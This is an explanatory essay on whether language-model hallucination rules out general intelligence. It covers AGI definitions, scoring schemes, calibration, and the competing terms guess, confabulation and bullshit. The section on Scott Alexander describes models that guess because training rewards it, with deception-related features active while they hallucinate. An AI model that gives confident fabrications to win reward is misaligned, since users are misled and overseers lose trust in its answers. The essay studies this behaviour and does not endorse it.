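# Whether hallucination disqualifies language models from general intelligence

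## What hallucination and general status mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, and it sometimes states false things as if they were established facts. For example, one test question asks for the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa, and a good answer points that out. A model may instead describe a strategy, perhaps with a landing and a date, in the same confident tone it would use for a real campaign. The question comes from *A Definition of AGI*, in which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) assembled tests for how close AI systems come to general intelligence. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and found that both frequently made things up.

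Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false claim that a language model states as fact. The term is disputed, but the larger disagreement is over what the behaviour proves. Some critics hold that a system that hallucinates lacks something any general intelligence must have. Others see hallucination as guessing that better training and checking can reduce, and they add that people also misremember things with confidence.

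### How a model learns to write

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The model is a network of simple units joined by adjustable connections, and at each step it produces a probability for every possible next piece. When the prediction is poor, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same process of error and adjustment for modern AI in general. To write, the model picks a next piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

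Pretraining produces a model that continues documents, so developers train it further to answer people. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps. Developers first train the model on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable response. People then rank alternative responses, a separate model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model towards responses that this separate model scores highly.

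Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model sees only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern from them. The model still picks up many facts this way, because people write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" far more often than anything else. But "she was born on 4 March" and "she was born on 9 March" are equally good English, and if the training text hardly mentions the woman, the model has little basis for choosing between them. Feedback can discourage false answers, but people who rank answers can mark down only the false ones they notice.

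GPT-2 XL, an old model pretrained without the later training stages, could write fluent text with very little truth in it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that when given the opening words "The population of Mars is approximately", the model continued with 6.6 billion people and a matching population density. Given a prompt in which Napoleon won at Waterloo, it continued the story smoothly. Later models do much better on questions like these, but their mistakes are still well written.

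Fluent detail from a person is at least weak evidence of knowledge, since someone who can talk for ten minutes about a military campaign has usually read about it. A model can produce such detail as easily as any other text. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out that current models are fluent by default, so sounding plausible does not distinguish one response from another. They instead call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. On that reading, "as if it knew it" describes the form of the answer, not what, if anything, the model believes.

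### Three failings under one name

The word "hallucination" has had several meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. When models began answering questions without a source document, the meaning widened to include false statements about the world.

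Liu and colleagues show how much these senses can differ. Suppose a user supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on factual questions might not, because it is true.

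The most obvious kind of hallucination is a false claim about something real. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Another model wrongly credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone.

A model can also contradict a document the user supplied. Liu and colleagues imagine a news article in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion, below analysts' forecast of $2.3 billion. In the model's summary, the company beat the forecast. The right information was in the prompt, so the error came from misreading it, and anyone with the article can catch it.

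Language models also invent sources, people and events. Huang and colleagues give the example of an answer that blames the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) mentions legal filings that contained invented citations. In April 2026 South Africa withdrew a national AI policy after the news site News24 checked its references. At least six named real journals but cited articles that those journals had never published, according to RubicOnline, which presents the case as an example of language-model error.

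These failings overlap. Inventing an article also means falsely claiming that it exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They class this as contradicting the user's prompt, though one could equally call it a false claim about spelling. The Napoleon answer is an invention, but the false premise came from the question.

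False claims and inventions matter most for the question of general intelligence. In both, the model typically answers closed-book, using what it learned in training without search or other tools, and it answers as if it had knowledge it lacks. Misreading a document raises a separate worry about careful reading, which matters when a model answers from pages it has just looked up.

### Guessing, declining and calibration

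Suppose Anna and Ben take a ten-question quiz with four options per question, and both know the same six answers. Anna guesses the other four and gets one right by chance. Ben leaves those four blank. Leaving a question blank or saying "I don't know" is called abstention. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so Anna scores 70% and Ben scores 60%. A marker who counts only right answers ranks Anna higher, although she knows no more than Ben.

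Another measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a person did not answer correctly. Anna had three such questions and answered all three wrongly. Ben had four and answered none. For a language model, this share is the hallucination rate.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 differ in much the same way. Their figures below come from OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

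| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Ben | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 75% for o4-mini and 26% for the newer model. This measure and the one in the last column are both legitimate, but rates from one can't be compared with rates from the other. Neither means much without the accuracy beside it. By the measure in the last column, a model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declines every question has a rate of zero but is useless.

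Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated person gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same idea to a model's probabilities, which can be read as accurate confidences if the model is calibrated. If Anna answers ten questions, says she is certain of every answer, and gets seven right, her calibration is poor. If she gives the same answers but says she is certain of six correct ones and 25% sure of each of the other four, her calibration is perfect, because one of those four is right. She has still answered every question.

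Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence fits the facts, differs from abstention, which is choosing not to answer when confidence is low. Kim and colleagues would not count an answer honestly marked "25% sure" as a hallucination, because they treat low-confidence answers, like "I don't know", as expressions of uncertainty.

Language models sometimes give wrong answers even when they are allowed to decline. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

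Not every wrong answer is a guess, either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce common human misconceptions. If one of Anna's six "known" answers were a popular myth, she would give the same wrong answer every time without guessing.

Published research often doesn't separate confident errors from expressions of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so. A reported hallucination figure may therefore include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty.

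### AGI and the scales of capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that equal or surpass the human brain and could take over nearly any work that needs a human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg arrived at the same phrase independently in 2001. Most definitions compare machines with people, but they differ on which people and which tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide that standard into ten abilities, with avoiding hallucination as one component, and add up a score on which 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

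Other researchers define general intelligence by levels instead of a single threshold. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework grades a system on performance (how well it does a task, compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The framework placed the systems of about 2024 at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". Those systems hallucinated a good deal, so hallucination cannot keep a model from the lowest level, and the dispute has to be about the higher ones.

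"General status" here means being classed as generally intelligent, under a definition of AGI or at some tier of a scale like this one. A system might meet one standard but not another, so anyone who argues from hallucination has to say which standard they mean.

### Disqualifier or shortfall

A disqualifier is a failing that by itself rules out general status, whatever the system's strengths. A shortfall also counts against a system, but other strengths may outweigh it, or further work may reduce it. The British driving test makes a similar distinction, since one dangerous fault fails a candidate but minor faults do so only if there are too many of them.

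Hendrycks and colleagues come close to describing a disqualifier when they imagine a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storing new memories. They write that this form of amnesia would severely limit the system despite its high total, and they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. Burnell and colleagues make a milder claim, sorting cognition into ten faculties and expecting a system with a significant weakness in any of them to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This leaves open whether such a system would still count as general.

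How to classify hallucination depends a good deal on what causes the wrong answers. Anna's quiz paper is compatible with two explanations. She may know that she is guessing at four questions and do it because the marking rewards it. If wrong answers were penalised, she would leave those questions blank, as Ben does. Or she may be unable to tell her guesses from the things she knows, in which case new marking rules would not help her pick out the four she should leave blank. She would then lack metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge, which Burnell and colleagues include among their ten faculties.

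The case that hallucination disqualifies language models from general intelligence is much stronger if they cannot tell a guess from knowledge. They may instead have this ability but answer too often when unsure, which would be a calibration shortfall. Wrong answers alone, however many, do not show which explanation is correct.

There are two questions here: whether hallucination rules out general status for current language models, and whether it rules it out permanently for any network that learns to predict text and then learns from feedback. A yes to the second implies a yes to the first, but not the reverse. The first depends on how often current models hallucinate and how reliable a general agent has to be. The second depends on why models hallucinate, because current models could fall short for reasons that a change in training would remove.

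## The argument for disqualification and the definitions of AGI behind it

To get from wrong answers to a verdict on general intelligence, a critic needs a claim about what general intelligence requires and another about what the wrong answers reveal. Anyone who thinks the problem is permanent has to add a claim about what training can change. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The requirement: any general intelligence can tell what it knows from what merely seems plausible.
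2. The diagnosis: hallucination shows that language models lack this ability and do not just use it badly.
3. The permanence premise: training and retrieval can hide the lack but not supply the ability.

Retrieval means fetching documents at the time of the question so that the answer can rest on them.

If every general intelligence has a certain ability (the requirement) and current language models lack it (the diagnosis), then current models are not general intelligences. Concluding that language models can never be general intelligences also takes the permanence premise, that nothing could give them the ability. The same distinction applies to the eyesight check in the British driving test. Every driver must be able to read a number plate from 20 metres, so a candidate who can't read one fails that day. But glasses may help, so the examiner can't conclude that the candidate will never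 drive without knowing that nothing could correct their sight.

Reducing errors can hide a missing ability without supplying it. Suppose chemistry is Anna's worst subject and her teacher tells her to leave every chemistry question blank. She gives fewer wrong answers, but she also skips the ones she could have answered correctly, and she is no better at spotting her own guesses. If the teacher gives her the textbook instead, she again makes fewer mistakes without learning anything about the limits of her memory. According to the permanence premise, teaching a model to decline and giving it a search engine both work like this. The premise would be false if training made a model decline the right questions, including questions on subjects the training never covered.

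Nobody can always tell knowledge from guesswork, so the requirement needs a threshold. Requiring perfection would rule out every person, but a mediocre model might pass if it only had to be slightly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Critics also have to apply the same threshold when they judge whether a model meets the requirement. If they require only ordinary human self-knowledge, they can't treat any confident error as proof that a model lacks it, because people with ordinary self-knowledge make confident errors too.

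The diagnosis also combines two claims, that models lack the ability and that hallucination shows this. The first could be true even if the second is false, because someone can give a wrong answer like Anna's while knowing that they are guessing.

### Marcus's three claims

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives a version of this argument in *Humans versus Machines*. He blames hallucination on three failings: language models cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, they have no reliable reasoning process to guarantee their inferences, and they cannot check the facts in their own work. In his account, a model produces everything it writes, true or false, by reconstructing the words that are likely in a given context.

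The claim about truth and falsehood supports the diagnosis if the requirement is changed slightly, from telling true statements from false ones to telling knowledge from guesswork. These are different abilities. A student who believes a popular myth can't tell that it is false, but she may know exactly which of her other answers were guesses.

Marcus supports the claim by arguing that true and false answers come from the same process. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one process can also produce a signal that separates the two. A weather forecaster uses the same method every day, yet a 95% chance of rain is a better reason to cancel a picnic than a 55% chance. Similarly, a language model can put most of its probability on one answer when asked about a famous capital, and spread it over many dates when asked for an obscure person's birthday. Marcus's diagnosis holds only if the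 model has no such signal or cannot use it.

Unreliable reasoning is weaker evidence for the diagnosis. Someone who multiplies three-digit numbers in her head will often be wrong, but she may know it and say "roughly". Marcus's claim works better as a separate argument for disqualification, based on the requirement that a general intelligence reason reliably. He states that requirement in the same essay, writing that the goal of AGI should be machines that can reliably reason and plan about much of the world. No person meets the requirement if it literally means a guarantee of correct inference, but Marcus rejects human error as the standard.

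The claim that models cannot check their work supports the diagnosis more directly, because a system that checked its answers might catch a guess before stating it. If "cannot" means that no amount of training would help, the claim also supports the permanence premise. The claim best fits a model that writes an answer in one pass and stops. A system that looks up the answer and revises it has done some checking, even if people disagree over whether that checking counts as the model's own.

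Marcus's main argument that hallucination is permanent is that the process that lets a model generalise also creates hallucinations, so even perfect data would leave some errors. A model that has read thousands of biographies can write a sensible sentence about a person it has never encountered, and the same skill lets it invent a date of birth. But a model that never stopped making mistakes could still notice them and mark them as doubtful, which would meet the requirement.

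Marcus does not extend the verdict to all AI. He expects the field to do better eventually, probably with differently structured systems that treat facts as "first-class citizens", programmers' term for things a program can store and handle directly.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus appeal to history to support the requirement itself in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to a 2026 *Nature* essay in which Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that later writers weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or economically useful work. One of their sources is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This history supports requiring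 reliability more than it supports requiring self-knowledge, since an agent might achieve its goals without knowing what it knows. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an agent that acts on its guesses as if they were facts will miss many of its goals.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment, published by Loru and colleagues in 2025, in which people and language models judged the reliability of news outlets under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the input included a warning about the uncertainty. The result supports the diagnosis, because an explicit warning did little to change the models' answers. But training that rewarded a model for always giving a verdict would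 produce the same behaviour, so the result isn't conclusive.

The essay's broader lesson is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons, for example, learned to pick out people even in new photographs, which doesn't show that they grasped the concept of a person. By the same reasoning, wrong answers do not prove that a system lacks an ability, which limits the diagnosis.

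### Four points out of a hundred

Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that scores AI systems out of 100. It gives 10 points to each of ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. One of the ten, long-term memory retrieval, is split into 6 points for fluency, which covers tasks such as listing uses for a pencil in one minute, and 4 for avoiding hallucination. By comparison, the paper gives 4 points to working out a rule from examples and 2 each to calculus and history.

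Examiners switch off search and other tools for the hallucination item because Hendrycks and colleagues regard search as a workaround for weak memory. Some sample questions contain a false premise, like the one about Napoleon in South Africa. Another asks about the context of Winston Churchill's 1961 inaugural address, a speech that John F. Kennedy gave. The numerical test is a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 4 on the item, although GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's.

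Hendrycks and colleagues treat avoiding hallucination as a matter of retrieving stored knowledge accurately, and they do not include metacognition among their ten abilities. Their definition therefore requires a general intelligence to avoid hallucinating but does not directly require it to know what it knows.

### Which answers the 5% counts

SimpleQA contains 4,326 short questions on subjects such as science, history and entertainment, according to *HalluLens* (2025). In the paper that introduced it, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the researchers checked 300 of the graded answers themselves, they disagreed with the model on two. Grading errors are therefore small compared with a 5% limit. The choice of denominator matters more, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify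 one.

Wrong answers could be a share of all the questions, of the questions that the model tried to answer, or of the questions that it did not answer correctly. SimpleQA's own paper leans towards attempted questions, since one of its main figures is the share of attempts that are correct. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) follows the same grading scheme and also reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, these are the most wrong answers a model could give and still stay under 5%:

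| Wrong answers as a share of | Model with 240 right | Model with 600 right | Model with 950 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Questions attempted | 12 | 31 | 49 |
| Questions not answered correctly | 37 | 19 | 2 |

With the denominator in the bottom row, a model that knows more is allowed fewer mistakes. If it answers 950 questions correctly, only 50 are left in the denominator, and three mistakes would put it over the limit. Counting all questions is the most lenient choice because it gives the largest denominator. The smaller GPT-5 model gpt-5-thinking-mini would still fail, since it answered 26% of SimpleQA questions wrongly in OpenAI's results.

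A model could also pass without being able to distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A model that always abstains would have a hallucination rate of zero. (Its rate as a share of attempts would be undefined, but one correct answer would make it zero.) Another model might answer 96% of questions correctly and give false answers to the other 4% with complete confidence. It would pass if the examiner calculated the rate as a share of all questions or of all attempts.

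Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against the silent model. They usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for earning an item's points, so an examiner could still withhold them. A model that stayed silent on everything would also lose its points for general knowledge. But a model that answered common questions and declined every obscure one would meet the numerical test, even if it knew many of the obscure answers.

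*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* suggests a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer, and minus *p* points for a wrong answer. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 90% when *p* is nine. A model that declines every question scores zero, and one that declines questions it could have answered misses out on points.

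Hendrycks and colleagues set a 5% limit on hallucination without giving a human result for comparison. For the fluency tasks, they instead require the performance of a typical well-educated adult. If AGI means matching such an adult, the natural comparison would be how often that adult gives confident wrong answers to the same questions without a search engine.

### What a failed item does to the total

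Only a score of 100% counts as AGI on this definition. A system that was perfect except for hallucination would get full marks in nine domains and 6 out of 10 in memory retrieval, for a total of 96%, so it would fall short. It would also fall short if its only weakness were keeping a musical beat, which is worth one point. Hendrycks and colleagues name hallucination among the major barriers that developers still have to overcome, but under their scoring it disqualifies a system only in the way that any other missed item would.

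The result might change if the ten domains combined in another way. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for complete failure in another. Human abilities depend on one another, Fourati argues: reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs durable long-term memory. A general system should therefore be competent in every domain. The proposed measure starts from a family of averages, in which each *s* is a domain score between 0 and 1:

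M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores reduce M(p) more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p approaches negative infinity. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

Lowering p makes gains in weaker domains count for more. If a system scores 90% in one domain and 30% in another, a small gain in the weaker domain raises the arithmetic mean as much as an equal gain in the stronger one. Under the geometric mean, the gain in the weaker domain has three times the effect of the gain in the stronger one, and under the harmonic mean it has nine times the effect.

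The system that fails only on hallucination has a geometric mean of the tenth root of 0.6 and a harmonic mean of 10 / (9 + 1/0.6). The table compares this system with one that is perfect except for a zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information.

| How the ten domains combine | Fails only on hallucination | Fails only on memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 96% | 90% |
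| Geometric mean | 95.0% | 25% |
| Harmonic mean | 93.75% | Almost 0% |
| Lowest score | 60% | Almost 0% |
| Fourati's measure | About 95% | About 38% |

Fourati's measure hardly changes the verdict on hallucination, because a model that gets zero for hallucination but full marks for fluency still scores 60% in the retrieval domain. Memory storage is a whole domain, so a zero there brings the harmonic mean almost to zero. A zero on hallucination would have had the same effect if Hendrycks and colleagues had made it a separate domain. How damaging the failure looks therefore depends on how they grouped the abilities.

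The new measure gives real models much lower scores. Fourati gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (The current version of *A Definition of AGI* has GPT-5 at 57%.) GPT-5's zero for memory storage accounts for much of its drop. If GPT-5 stopped hallucinating, its arithmetic mean would rise by four points, but its geometric mean would rise by only about 1.7 points because that zero would remain.

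GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. Using one trillionth instead would cut GPT-5's mean to about 4%. Fourati also cites the finding that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on others. This correlation fits the idea that abilities support one another, but it doesn't show that a system with one weak ability cannot use its strong ones.

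### Reliability and metacognition in Google DeepMind's frameworks

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the requirement. It calls metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help, "key prerequisites" for generality. It adds that knowing when to ask includes an awareness of one's own limits, which it relates to calibration. A system that could not tell its guesses from its knowledge would often fail to ask when it should.

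Morris and colleagues treat reliability as part of the performance they require of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that a model which writes code or does mathematics but is "not reliably correct" does not yet perform well enough. They judged the leading models of September 2023 "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" on tasks involving factuality. They also quote Marcus's 2022 definition, which calls for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". That definition sets the minimum at human reliability, which is well short of perfection.

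Morris and colleagues do not clearly treat either quality as disqualifying. A system reaches a level by performing well enough on most tasks. They expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent even though they don't perform consistently at everything. They leave open whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory.

They also set a stricter test: to show that a system is not an AGI at some level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. They make an exception for failures so specialised or unusual that they hardly matter in practice. Answering factual questions is neither, so the exception would not cover a system that hallucinated much more often than people make comparable errors.

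*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a later Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), also allows for gaps in ability. It describes generality as a floor of ability that can coexist with "valleys" of weaker performance. People have uneven skills too, so the paper measures a model's unevenness against a human population. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored about two standard deviations above the average for human experts on a mathematics contest and one below the human average on visual puzzles. Under this approach, hallucination would be another valley, and its depth would depend on how often people make comparable errors.

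Google DeepMind's 2026 framework of ten faculties comes closest to making hallucination disqualifying. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. One of the faculties, metacognition, includes knowing one's limits and what is in one's memory, judging how likely an answer is to be right and where a piece of information came from, and noticing errors. If Marcus is right that models cannot check their own work, they would score lower on noticing errors.

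Comparing systems with people keeps this standard moderate. Burnell and colleagues propose to test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system and with the same tools. A system that scores above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample in each. That median would give the requirement a usable threshold, under which a general intelligence would have to monitor its own knowledge about as well as a typical adult does.

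A single score for metacognition could still hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues note that the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of all its tasks, so good judgment about how to study could offset poor calibration, much as fluency offsets hallucination in *A Definition of AGI*. Good tests of metacognition are also scarce. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they launched a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

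The levels and the ten faculties both concern what a system can do, whatever process it uses. Marcus's observation that a model's errors come from a different process than a person's would not count against the model under either framework. The errors would count to the extent that they lowered its performance.

Reliability is not one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between answers to the same question as noise that examiners should measure. They class a system's willingness to take risks as a "propensity", which is a tendency rather than an ability. Propensities affect reliability but are not included in the ten cognitive scores. A model would therefore lose marks for metacognition if it could not recognise its guesses, but might lose none if it recognised them and answered anyway because training had rewarded answering.

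## Mistake, guess, confabulation or bullshit

The diagnosis holds that models cannot tell what they know from what merely seems plausible. Calling a model's false statement a guess already rejects that diagnosis, because people who guess know they are unsure. Someone who calls it a confabulation nearly accepts the diagnosis, since people who confabulate do not notice that they are making things up. "Mistake" and "bullshit" carry other assumptions.

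| Word | Home field | Definition | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Theory of knowledge | A false statement that comes from a failed attempt to say something true | An aim of giving true answers, whether its own or its developers' |
| Guess | Decision theory and educational testing | An answer that someone chooses to give while unsure of it | Lower confidence in this answer than in the ones it knows, and the ability to hold back because of it |
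| Confabulation | Neurology and psychiatry | A false memory or explanation that a person sincerely offers as true | A gap in its information that it fills without detecting the gap |
| Bullshit | Philosophy | A statement by someone indifferent to whether it is true | A way of producing statements that takes no account of their truth |

Of the four terms, "mistake" commits the speaker to the least. A road map has no aims, but it can contain a mistake because its makers wanted it to be accurate. A chatbot's false answers are mistakes in at least this sense, since developers train chatbots on human feedback partly to make their answers accurate, as Pantsar and Fabry note in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024). They also distinguish these mistakes from bugs. A bug makes a program run in a way its programmers did not intend, whereas a model that gives a false date is usually running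 as designed but did not learn the right pattern in training.

Mistakes alone leave the diagnosis open, since a student who believes a popular myth may still be very good at spotting her own guesses.

### Scott Alexander's case for guessing

The blogger Scott Alexander argues for "guess" in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. At school he filled in "C" whenever he did not know the answer to a multiple-choice question. He says the same logic applies when a test offers no options. If a student is asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico, "John Smith" has perhaps one chance in 10,000 of being right, which is better than a blank. Alexander extends the point to essays with a spoof answer in which Thomas Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910, the machine makes cheap gin from cotton, and a historian called John Smith is cited as the source.

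Embarrassment keeps most students from handing in essays like that. Alexander argues that a language model has no shame and that its training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones, so it guesses until developers train it to stop. Kalai and colleagues also compare models to students facing hard exam questions, and blame training and grading that reward guessing. On this view, hallucination is a failure of calibration. Alexander treats it instead as an alignment problem, in which the model is clever enough to pursue what its training rewarded, which differs from what its users want.

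This refutes the diagnosis only if the model in some sense registers that its answer is probably wrong. Alexander's evidence is that researchers find deception-related features active inside a hallucinating model. He originally called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. The model differs from a liar in that it has no better answer than "John Smith" to hide.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave a good reason to doubt that such activity amounts to knowing. The commenter cited two brain-imaging studies, by Cabeza and colleagues in 2001 and by Slotnick and Schacter in 2004, which found different brain activity for true and false memories even when people endorsed both equally. A model could likewise contain a signal of doubt that has no effect on what it writes. Its output would then not count as a guess, because guessing requires both a signal of doubt and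 the ability to hold back.

The comparison between training and an exam is also looser than Alexander suggests. As another reader pointed out, a model in pretraining does not give a single answer, and its penalty depends on how little probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If it has no information about which of 365 days is someone's birthday, it will do better on average by spreading its probability evenly than by putting 90% on one day. Pretraining therefore penalizes confident wrong guesses, but it gives the model no way to leave the question blank. The problem arises when the finished model has to write an answer, because the program then picks one date from those probabilities and the sentence around it sounds certain.

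When readers asked how a guess differs from an answer, Alexander replied that they differ in degree. He is 99.99999% sure that Paris is the capital of France and might be 10% sure of something else, and only social rules make him present the two differently. That may well be right, but it weakens his case, because if every answer is a guess, calling hallucinations guesses doesn't show that the model can tell them apart from its better answers.

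One commenter suggested a more useful contrast. Most people will stop guessing if you ask them to and promise not to penalize blank answers, whereas in models the habit seems more deeply ingrained. A model that stopped guessing when asked, but still answered the questions it could get right, would fit Alexander's description. If it kept guessing, it might be unable to tell which answers were guesses, or it might have learned the habit too thoroughly for an instruction to override it.

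### The case for confabulation

Some of Alexander's readers thought psychology already had a better word, "confabulation". One quoted the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who describe it as "honest lying", in which a patient says something plainly false without knowing it is false or intending to deceive anyone. The same reader mentioned Michael Gazzaniga's work in the 1970s with split-brain patients, whose brain halves could no longer communicate normally. The left half would invent explanations for actions that the right half had started.

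Alexander said that he dropped a neurological comparison of this kind from an earlier draft, partly because he could not see how training would encourage that sort of error. This is not a strong objection, because training can produce a failure of self-monitoring without rewarding it, simply by teaching a model to write fluently and not teaching it to notice when it lacks information.

If "confabulation" fits, it supports the diagnosis better than "mistake" does, but how much better depends on which confabulators the critic has in mind. The same reader cited William Hirstein, who argues that healthy people also confabulate when they make up an answer instead of admitting that they don't know. Those people can usually tell what they know, so a single confabulation shows only that their self-monitoring failed once. To establish that models can't tell what they know, a critic would have to show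 that their monitoring fails generally, as it might in a patient with severe brain damage.

### Frankfurt's bullshit and ChatGPT

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term in his essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986. He builds his account on an anecdote from Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. When Pascal was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out, she told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like.

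In Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein objected that Pascal was not even trying to get her description right. She was not lying, since she really did feel bad, and she had not made a careless error about dogs. Frankfurt takes this indifference to how things really are to be the essence of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who must think she knows the truth to lead people away from it, a bullshitter needs no opinion about the truth. He conceals that he does not care whether he is reporting facts. What he says may still be true by accident. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still a fake because of how it was made.

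In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this account to ChatGPT. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which lacks that intention. As the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) explains, they take indifference to mean having no attitude towards whether a statement is true. A program with no attitudes automatically meets that condition, so they conclude that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. They also suggest that it may produce hard bullshit, because its design leads readers to think that a being with beliefs and intentions wrote the text.

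Fisher replies that the argument for soft bullshit is incomplete, because something can lack any attitude towards the truth without bullshitting. Stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" have no such attitude, but they aren't bullshitting because they aren't saying anything. Saying something normally takes intentions, which a mindless program would lack. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention attitudes, under which a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a claim it hasn't first assessed for truth. Models can bullshit in this sense but don't have to, since developers could add a step that assesses claims first.

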